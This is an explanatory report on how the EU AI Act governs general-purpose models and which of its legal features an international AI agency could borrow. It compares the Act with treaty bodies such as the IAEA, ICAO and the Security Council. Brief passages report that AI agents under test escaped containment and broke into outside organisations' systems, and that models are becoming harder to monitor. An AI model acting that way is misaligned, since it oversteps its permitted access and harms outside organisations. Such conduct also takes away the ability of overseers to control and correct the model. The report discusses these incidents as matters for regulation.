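# What an international AI agency can and cannot borrow from the EU's AI Act governance

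## How the EU governs advanced AI models

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states. One part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. A single body, the European Commission, supervises these models. The Commission, which is the EU's executive arm, can question developers, test their models, demand changes and impose fines. These powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

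People who want global rules for advanced AI often look to this arrangement as a template. They need to determine how much of it would still work if states set it up by treaty, without the European Union to support it.

An international AI agency usually means a standing body that states create by agreement to set, monitor or enforce rules on advanced AI. Proposed designs range from collecting and publishing evidence to inspecting developers and stopping a dangerous model. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, and three civil-society organisations have written to EU leaders asking them to back it. None of the proposed agencies yet regulates the leading developers.

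The Commission's powers over AI rest on four features of the EU's legal order that long predate the AI Act: directly applicable law, a court with compulsory jurisdiction, a common budget and qualified-majority voting. Knowing who holds which power under the Act, and how a case moves from suspicion to a fine, makes it easier to see what each feature contributes.

### Who decides and who advises

Under *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to its AI Office. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* reproduces, makes the Office a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

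In the spring of 2026 the Office employed more than 125 people in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Only some of them do supervisory work. The Office also promotes AI in robotics, health care and small business, so an international agency that copied it whole would have to both promote and police the industry.

National authorities are responsible for much of the rest. Article 70 obliges every member state to name authorities that check AI systems on its own market. In the Act's vocabulary, a system is a product, such as a tool that screens job applicants, and a model is the trained network inside it. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, rewrote Article 75 and changed the division of responsibility between the EU and national authorities. The European Commission's text of *Article 75*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive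 competence over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model therefore falls under the AI Office. Exceptions leave some systems with national authorities, including systems in products under older EU safety law and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

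National authorities can raise concerns about the AI systems the Office supervises, but they cannot veto its decisions. They may ask the Office to look into a suspected infringement, and within four months it must tell them that it will act or explain why it won't. The Office must notify a country's authority before it bans a system from that country's market or recalls it, and the authority must help with inspections on its own territory. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that has broken the rules on these systems.

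The other bodies in the Act give advice, which the Commission may reject. Member states sit on the AI Board, which coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission. Ireland chaired the Board's meeting of 18 November 2026 as holder of the rotating presidency of the EU Council, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Uuk reports that the Board endorsed new rules at that meeting under which it will elect its chair for two years. The Board hears about enforcement regularly, and the Commission's activities were also on the agenda in September, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). But no government on the Board can stop a case against a developer, even one from its own country.

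The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts for the scientific panel, on renewable 24-month terms. They serve in a personal capacity, most work in academia, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Members include two Americans, two Canadians, one Chinese national and one Australian, so citizens of rival powers already sit together on a body that advises an AI regulator, though not as government representatives. The panel also has one formal power that the Board lacks, which is to issue qualified alerts.

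The advisory forum includes companies, start-ups, academics, think tanks and civil society. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. The forum has no formal role in cases against particular models.

### From a warning to a fine

Members of the scientific panel might, for example, come to suspect that a model already on sale in the EU can help attackers break into hospital networks.

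Members of the scientific panel can propose a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk. Under the panel's implementing regulation, at least a simple majority must support the alert. The drafters wanted that threshold because of the consequences an alert can have for the company concerned. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or that it belongs among the models "with systemic risk", the most capable class, which the Act defines chiefly by the computing power used in training. The alert must give facts and reasons and name a point of contact at the company. After informing the Board, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to, and Article 90 gives the panel no appeal if the Commission does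 not act.

If the Commission takes the matter up, it will probably begin with questions. The AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, and the Commission may then send a request for information. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must supply the information and remains responsible for the reply even if its lawyers write it. The panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own work.

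Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model, after consulting the Board, if the company's answers do not settle whether it complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. This is the step that requires technical skill. The Commission can require access through an API, an interface that lets outside software query the model, or through other technical means, including source code. A 2026 implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the means, components and conditions of access, and sets out how it may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

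If the tests confirm the suspicion about hospital networks, the Commission can use Article 93 to demand that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a company that does not comply faces a fine. The Commission can demand that the developer reduce the risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and then close the case. These powers suit a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but it is hard to see what a recall would achieve once thousands of users have downloaded the model's files.

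The fine comes last in the Act and has the most safeguards. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and let it reply. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company made, including those in a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

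The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can send a request without an alert from the panel, and it can fine a company for a false answer, or for refusing access to a model, even if it never considers a recall.

### The record since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers in the week of 24 August 2026. The closest thing to an official date comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that it had happened that week. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August. Reports that give 1 September appear to have mistaken the Commission's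 public confirmation for the first requests. The Commission gave that confirmation at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried the news that afternoon. A third reported date, 29 August, cannot be right because Virkkunen's interview was published three days earlier.

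It is unclear how many companies received a request. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal queries. The Commission also sent security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen would not say which or how many, but said the Commission had left some providers out because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. The security questions covered protection against model theft by people or by an AI, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety advice, and the monitoring of models after release.

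The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but may not answer it falsely, and if the company does not reply, the Commission follows up with a formal decision. The Commission seems to be taking a similar approach here. According to Euractiv, a developer that does not reply can expect another request, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101, read literally, would let the Commission fine a developer for ignoring the first letter, so the Commission appears to have started more gently than it had to.

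After agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems over the summer, the two companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and afterwards supplied questions for the Office's requests to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk adds.

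The Commission's account of the panel's work mentions no qualified alert. The experts got their questions into the requests within weeks by meeting the people who wrote them. That suggests a good working relationship, but the qualified alert is still untested. It is a formal warning meant for the harder case in which the Commission would rather not act.

The public record up to early December 2026 also shows no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine, so the Court has had no fine to review. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a briefing on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The signatories of the open letter asking EU leaders to back Canada's proposal also asked for this escalation, from evaluations to removal from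 the market and fines. They also made what seems a more serious point, that the Act's heaviest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves and that the EU needs the capacity to check.

The Commission has few people to evaluate models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall, but the members of the scientific panel have other jobs. A team this size can read replies to a questionnaire. It is not yet known whether it could evaluate several leading models at once, against companies that know those models far better, because it has not yet had to.

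Legal experts have also questioned whether the powers extend to models that escape from tests, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The difficulty probably lies in Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent that leaves a closed test and enters a real company's network does not clearly fit either category. Regnier maintains that the Act is fully enforced, and the Court will have to decide if a developer disagrees.

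### Where the four features come in

A body is supranational if it can make decisions that bind its member states, and often companies, without each state consenting to each one. It is intergovernmental if member governments run it and are bound only by obligations they have accepted. Most international organisations are intergovernmental. Governments make decisions in a political council, and a secretariat of permanent staff carries them out. The AI Act reverses these roles for general-purpose models. The Commission's staff prepare the decision, the Commission makes it, and the governments on the AI Board advise.

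The qualified alert needs none of the four features. Sixty scientists can warn any organisation about any model if someone gives them a secure channel and enough information.

The Commission first needs directly applicable law when it requests information, because it is then telling a company what it must do. Such law has force inside each member state as soon as the EU adopts it, so the company's duty to obey comes straight from the Act, without any national parliament having to pass a statute. The same holds for access to the model, a recall and a fine. Under an ordinary treaty, most states would need their own legislation for each of these steps, and a developer in a state that had not passed it could ignore the request.

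The need for a court is clearest when the Commission fines a company, which can then have the decision reviewed. Compulsory jurisdiction, in the strict sense, is a court's power to hear a case against a state without that state's agreement to the particular case. It matters when a government obstructs the Commission, for instance if a national authority refuses to help with an inspection that Article 75 obliges it to support. The Commission can take that member state to the Court of Justice, and the state cannot refuse to be a party.

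The EU's common budget pays for the staff at every step, but model evaluation depends on it most, because testing takes engineers and computing power before anyone knows whether the company has done wrong. Money recovered from offenders would arrive too late to fund that work. Common funding also means that a government cannot end an investigation into one of its own companies by withholding a contribution to the AI Office.

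EU governments use qualified-majority voting to make the rules, but not at any step of enforcement between the alert and the fine. In the EU Council a qualified majority normally means 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. The Council adopted the AI Act this way, together with the European Parliament. A committee of member states also votes by qualified majority on the detailed rules for fining developers. An agency without such voting could still apply its existing rules, but it would struggle to change them as the technology changed. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and by 27 July the new division of powers in Article 75 was law in every member state, including any whose government preferred the old one.

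## Law that binds companies without national legislation

The Digital Omnibus became law in 27 countries at once because it is a regulation, a type of EU law that needs no national statute. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) defines the types of EU legal act. A regulation applies generally and is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive binds each state to a result but lets national authorities choose the form and methods. A decision binds those to whom it is addressed, and recommendations and opinions are not binding.

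The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies without national legislation. If the EU had passed it as a directive, a developer would face 27 national laws, some of them probably late. EUR-Lex gives the example of working time, where a directive sets mandatory rest periods and a weekly limit on hours, and each country writes its own law to apply them.

### One order to one developer

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can issue a decision ordering a developer to open a model to testers. The order can cover the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do. If the danger is urgent and the Commission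 sees an infringement at first sight, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The order binds the developer because the AI Act is directly applicable law, so France did not have to pass a statute first.

Direct effect lets a developer rely on an EU rule in a national court. If a French authority tried to enforce the Act's model rules against a developer, the developer could argue in a French court that Article 88 reserves that power to the Commission. The judge would have to treat Article 88 as law the developer can invoke, not as a matter solely between France and the EU.

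Under the principle of primacy, EU law prevails over conflicting national law. If the French parliament later forbade companies to show source code to any foreign body, a French judge would have to set that statute aside where it blocked the Commission's order. A statute passed for national security would raise a harder question, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

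### How the Court went beyond the treaty

The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 mentioned neither direct effect nor primacy. The Court of Justice derived both from it within seven years.

Direct effect came out of a customs dispute. In September 1960 the Dutch company Van Gend & Loos imported a resin from Germany and paid 8% duty. The company argued that the rate had been 3% when the treaty took effect, and that Article 12 forbade member states to raise duties on trade with one another. A Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether a company could rely on that article. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments told the Court that it could not, according to the Court's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963). They argued that the article imposed an obligation on states, and the German government added that a German customs duty that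 breached it would still be valid in German law.

The Court held that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included citizens as well as states. Article 12 could have direct effect because it was a clear and unconditional prohibition that needed no further legislation. The Court also saw a practical benefit, because people who defend their own rights in court help to supervise governments.

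Three of the six member states thus learned in court that the treaty they had signed was stronger than they had thought. Governments negotiating an AI agency know this history, so they would probably draft its treaty to prevent a court from giving it more force than they intended.

The Court of Justice established the primacy of European law over national law in 1964. Flaminio Costa, who held shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised, refused to pay his electricity bill. He argued in a Milan court that the nationalisation broke the treaty, as the University of Liège's *Costa ruling* recounts. Italy's Constitutional Court had already held that a later Italian law prevailed over the treaty. The Court of Justice held that the treaty prevailed because, unlike ordinary treaties, it had created a legal system that forms part of the member states' own legal systems, according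 to EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*.

The EU treaties still do not state the primacy of EU law over national law, and the member states have acknowledged it only in a declaration annexed to them. Primacy depends on national judges, who mostly apply it but maintain that it has some limits. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

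### What direct application does not do

The Commission has no bailiffs to collect its fines. Article 299 of the same treaty (European Union, 2020) makes a decision fining a company enforceable under the civil procedure of the country where the assets are. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement. But the article covers only payments. If a developer ignores a recall order, the Commission's main response under the AI Act is a fine.

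Directly applicable law does not guarantee quick enforcement. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies directly to companies, but 27 national authorities enforce it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this fragmentation has slowed enforcement and that the AI Act avoids it by letting the Commission itself fine model developers. An international agency would therefore need both rules that bind companies and the power to enforce them itself.

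EU law does not have the same force abroad. A court in California has no duty to enforce a Commission order, so the Commission relies largely on an American developer's wish to keep selling in Europe when the company has few assets there. Even Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the single market through the European Economic Area, have to make an EU regulation part of national law before it binds anyone there.

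### Why an ordinary treaty stops at the state

In an ordinary treaty, states make promises to one another. Whether the treaty also binds a company depends on the constitution of the state where the company operates. For an AI agency, the rules in the United States and China matter most, because the leading developers are based there.

The American rule is clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). American authorities had failed to inform José Ernesto Medellín and 50 other Mexican nationals of their right to consular help. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, which ruled in 2004 that the 51 were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling. Texas had sentenced Medellín to death, and when he asked a Texas court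 for that review, the court refused.

The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that American courts could not enforce it as domestic law. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise that the political branches would act in future. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The justices also noted that nobody had identified a country that treated such judgments as binding in its own courts. Bush's instruction did not change the outcome, because only Congress can turn a treaty of this kind into domestic law.

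An AI agency's order to a developer in San Francisco would have the same problem. The United States could be in breach of its treaty obligations even though the developer had broken no American law.

Under the ruling, a treaty can still be "self-executing" (take effect as domestic law without a statute) if it conveys that intention and the Senate approves it on that basis. Negotiators could try to write an AI treaty this way, but they would need two-thirds of the Senate, which often declares that the treaties it approves are not self-executing. Even then, Congress could override the treaty with a later statute, because American courts apply whichever is more recent, a rule the Court of Justice rejected in Costa's case.

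Chinese law is less clear because the Constitution does not specify what force a treaty has in a Chinese court. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law infers from legislative practice and court decisions that a treaty must first become a Chinese law or regulation. Under the Foreign Relations Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties (China Briefing, *New China Foreign Relations Law*, 2023). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones (*Chinese Foreign Relations Law*).

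For decades, China's civil law told courts to apply a treaty over a conflicting domestic rule in civil cases involving foreigners. The Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 has no such general provision, although courts still apply some commercial treaties, which mostly govern dealings between private parties. When a treaty has called for regulation of companies, as World Trade Organization rules do, China has generally acted through its own laws. An order to open an AI model to foreign testers would almost certainly need a domestic law too.

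China has also rejected anything like primacy for treaties. Article 30 of the 2023 law says treaties must not contravene the Constitution, and Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, calls this the first explicit statement of that ranking in a Chinese statute. Article 31 adds that carrying out a treaty must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest, which would give Beijing an easy ground for refusing an inspection. But a Chinese government that wanted to comply could get the necessary law passed more easily than an American president could.

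### Two inspectors in one nuclear plant

Two organisations check whether anyone has diverted uranium or plutonium from nuclear fuel plants in the EU. They check the same material in the same buildings, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, works through the Commission and has directly applicable law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposals for an AI agency, works through agreements with states.

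Euratom deals directly with operators. Anyone who runs a plant that uses or processes nuclear material must declare the plant's technical characteristics to the Commission, keep operating records and report on stocks and movements of the material. The Commission's inspectors may enter all relevant places, see the data and question the staff who handle the material. If an operator turns them away, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an urgent case the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

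The Commission can also punish the company, with penalties that range from a warning to withdrawing the nuclear material and include putting the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under outside management over nuclear material that had gone to the United States undeclared. The company sued, and in 1993 the Court of Justice upheld the decision.

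The IAEA makes its demands of governments. In the EU countries without nuclear weapons, it acts under an agreement with those states and Euratom. Plant operators send their nuclear material accounts to the European Commission, which reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors may visit a plant, take measurements and, under an additional protocol, go to other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. But their right of entry comes from the agreement. If an operator refuses entry, the IAEA complains to the state and to Euratom, and its director general can report the refusal to its board of governors. The board can call on the state to fix the problem and can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, but it cannot fine the operator or take over the plant.

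The IAEA's inspectors are at least as expert as Euratom's, and their findings carry more weight abroad. This suggests that an agency can inspect a great deal without directly applicable law, so long as the host government wants the inspection. Without such law, though, the agency lacks the power to deal with a company that resists, especially one that its own government is protecting. Even directly applicable law would not have helped the IAEA when North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, because an order to a plant manager would not have kept them in the country.

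### What other organisations use instead

Governments have found several ways to apply international rules to companies without copying the EU. These methods vary widely in speed and in how easily a state can escape them.

#### National implementing laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member state to pass laws that bind people and companies on its territory. Inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, visit commercial chemical plants, and national law requires the owners to let them in. Companies therefore have an enforceable duty, but only their own state can create it.

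Binding companies through national legislation can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress passed the American law implementing it only in October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began in 2000. Decades later, dozens of members still lack laws that cover all the basic measures. When members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals in November 2019, the change took effect internationally in about six months, but states then had to make sure that their own laws covered it.

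A state can also write exemptions for itself into the statute. The American law lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI company would surely ask for a similar clause covering model weights.

An AI agency would have the advantage of needing far fewer national laws, because only a handful of countries host the developers of the most capable models, while chemical plants exist almost everywhere. Statutes in the United States and China would cover most of those developers. For the same reason, if either country refused to ratify, ratifications elsewhere could not make up for it.

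#### Standards with the right to differ

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical standards for flying. Its council, made up of some of the member states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect after three months or more unless a majority of all members object. No state has to ratify it, but a state that finds it impracticable to comply can notify ICAO of a "difference" and keep its own rule. The United States publishes a long list of its differences. No state may keep its own rule over the high seas, where the international rules of the air apply to everyone.

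An airline's duties come from its national regulator, even over the high seas, where states promise to prosecute offenders. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, ICAO's council took about six months to adopt a standard requiring reinforced cockpit doors on large passenger aircraft by November 2003. The American regulator required the doors by April 2003, including on foreign airlines flying to the United States. ICAO acted quickly for a body of its size, but the American regulator, which could bar airlines from its market, acted faster.

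For AI, this system would suit matters on which states broadly agree, such as how to report an incident or describe a test. It is a poor way to restrict a dangerous model, because the state with the most to lose from the restriction can file a difference.

#### Amendments that bind unless a state refuses

An amendment to the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, binds every member that does not reject it in time. Treaties usually bind only the governments that ratify them, and governments often fail to ratify because other business comes first.

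The World Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months later. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. The United States did so on 18 July, when its health secretary and secretary of state jointly announced the rejection and objected on grounds of sovereignty. Under this procedure, amendments bind governments that don't respond, but a government that opposes them can opt out by sending a letter.

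The regulations also leave it to states to impose duties on companies. If a shipping line or airline has to disinfect a ship or aircraft, for instance, that duty comes from the country that applies the rules at its port or airport.

#### Adjustments that bind the outvoted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, comes closest to EU law-making. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already controls. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of the votes cast, provided this includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and none can opt out by filing a difference.

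In practice, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have agreed every adjustment by consensus, so no state has yet had to obey one it opposed. The option of a vote may still matter, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle. The parties agreed in September 2007 to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, and the change took effect in May 2008.

A state can leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice. Adjustments to the protocol cannot add a new substance, which takes an amendment that each state must ratify. The parties agreed to control HFCs, another group of refrigerants, in 2016, but China did not accept that amendment until 2021 and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. An AI treaty built this way could quickly lower a computing threshold it already contained, but covering a danger its drafters had not foreseen would take years of ratification.

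Even an adjustment binds chemical manufacturers only through national law. In the United States, that law is the Clean Air Act, which requires the environmental regulator to speed up its own phase-out when the protocol's schedule becomes faster. Congress agreed in advance to follow later international changes, so it doesn't have to vote on each one. Binding adjustments combined with a standing national law are probably the closest substitute for directly applicable law.

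This approach has limits. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were political commitments that American courts could not enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about handing legislative power to an international body. A standing AI statute would therefore need to say precisely which international decisions the American regulator must carry out. Congress could also repeal the statute, and no American court would set the repeal aside, whereas European judges can set aside national laws that conflict with EU law under the principle of primacy.

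### The Security Council as a counterexample

The UN Security Council is the strongest objection to the claim that nothing outside the EU compares. Its 15 members can take decisions that bind all 193 UN members, though the other 178 have no vote, and under the UN Charter those obligations prevail over other treaties. It can also act quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also puts individual people and companies on sanctions lists, and banks around the world then freeze their money.

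In principle, the UN Security Council could declare an AI model a threat to international peace and order all states to stop a named company from running it. States could not opt out of the order by filing a difference.

The company would still receive its orders from a government. A bank in Frankfurt freezes an account because an EU regulation requires it, and an American bank does so under a presidential order based on a statute. These national and regional laws also give courts an opportunity to object. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN sanctions list, because he had no chance to answer the case against him. The sanctions system works as well as it does because many states already have laws that let the government carry out Security Council decisions at once, much as the Clean Air Act does for the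 ozone treaty.

The UN Security Council has gone further at least once, in 1999, when it put Kosovo under a UN administration that issued regulations binding people and companies there directly. So an international body can legislate for companies without a national parliament. But the UN was then governing a territory after a war, and no one proposes a UN administration for the places where AI companies are based, such as California or Beijing.

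The larger difficulty is that each of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. The Council could act against a developer in almost any other country, but it could restrict an American or Chinese developer only if its own government let the decision pass.

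## A court whose jurisdiction states cannot decline

Yassin Abdullah Kadi went to an EU court to fight his UN sanctions listing because the UN had no court that would hear him. By contrast, a company that receives an order from the European Commission can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it. The Court can also rule on a case against a member state without that state's consent.

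### How an AI case would reach the Court

If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the developer has two months to ask for an annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must show that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the treaties or other EU law, or misused its powers. A developer whose model escaped during testing would probably argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, given the doubts over whether the AI Act covers such escapes.

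The developer would start in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months, but only on points of law, according to the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*.

Some of what the Commission and its advisers do probably cannot be challenged in court. Article 263 excludes recommendations and opinions, and a qualified alert from the scientific panel is only a warning. It is less clear whether the "simple requests" that the AI Office sent to developers in August can be challenged. Companies generally cannot challenge simple requests in competition law, but a court might treat the AI Office's requests as binding because the Commission can fine a developer for not answering.

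Judges review fines more closely than recalls. They can uphold or annul a recall order, and on complex technical questions they usually check for a manifest error without redoing the assessment. For fines, Article 101 in the European Commission's text gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction", so the judges can set a different amount. This is a little odd, since losing the European market could cost a developer far more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

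Intel's case shows that courts with full review can annul or reduce a fine. The Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion in 2009 for paying computer makers to favour its processors. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024. Between those two rulings, the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the part of the case that survived. The General Court cut that fine to about €237 million in December 2025.

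Officials who expect to defend a decision in court also have a reason to prepare it carefully. The implementing regulation on AI Act proceedings, in force since 10 August 2026, gives a developer facing a fine access to the Commission's file, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises.

If the obstacle is a government, the Commission can sue it. Under Article 258, the Commission first hears the government's side and then sends it a reasoned opinion setting out the breach. If the government does not comply, the Commission can go to the Court of Justice. Another member state can also bring the case under Article 259, after raising it with the Commission.

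A state that loses must comply with the judgment. If it doesn't, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a financial penalty. *Article 260* allows a lump sum, a recurring penalty or, as the Court reads it, both. The Commission proposes an amount based on the seriousness of the breach, its duration and the state's ability to pay, according to the European Commission's *Financial sanctions*, but the Court decides what the state must pay.

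AI cases could also reach the Court of Justice through national courts, for instance if a French judge is unsure whether Article 88 bars a French authority from acting. Under *Article 267*, any national court can refer such a question, and a court whose rulings cannot be appealed must do so. That duty has exceptions, but in March 2026 the Court held that a top court relying on one must give specific reasons, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *National courts of last instance must provide specific reasons*. A national court cannot declare a Commission decision invalid on its own, so a developer cannot avoid an order just by persuading a judge at home that it is unlawful.

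### Hungary's daily penalty

In December 2020 the Court held that Hungary had broken EU asylum law by, among other things, restricting access to the asylum procedure and unlawfully detaining applicants in transit zones on its border. Hungary closed the zones but left the other breaches in place, so the Commission sued again. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million at once and €1 million for every further day of delay (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-123/22*, 2024). The judges called the breach unprecedented because Hungary was deliberately avoiding a whole common policy and leaving other countries to receive the asylum seekers.

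Viktor Orbán's government missed payment deadlines in late August and on 17 September, and the Commission began deducting the debt from Hungary's share of the EU budget (Liboreiro, 2024). By early 2025 the Commission had recovered €293 million plus interest this way, according to its reply to Szabó (2025) in *Regarding the Execution of the Judgment of the Court of Justice*. Hungary had not told the Commission of any steps to comply.

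Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in April 2026, promised to settle the matter quickly. By July the penalties had reached almost €1 billion, and Magyar was asking for the money back. He expected to get it because the EU's next seven-year budget needs every government's consent (Zsiros, *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*, 2026). In September the two sides were considering whether Hungary could end the penalty by letting two temporary migration laws lapse, though experts doubted that this would satisfy the Court (Euronews, *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines*, 2026). Magyar said in November that the government wanted an agreement before the end of the year (Bódog, *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő*, 2026). The penalty was still running on 2 December, when a member of parliament from Magyar's party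 said it could end soon (Euronews, *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026). At the Court's rate, the total was by then about €1.1 billion.

Hungary has defied the Court for almost six years, and a change of government seems to have done more than the penalty to bring a settlement closer. Yet the Commission could collect the penalty without Hungary's cooperation, by deducting it from the large sums Hungary receives from the common budget. An AI agency that made no payments to its members could not collect this way, and even if it offered grants, the United States and China would hardly depend on them.

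### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do this by agreeing to bring it a particular dispute, or by joining a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the ICJ. A state can also file a declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. About 75 of the UN's 193 members have such declarations in force, many of which exclude certain disputes.

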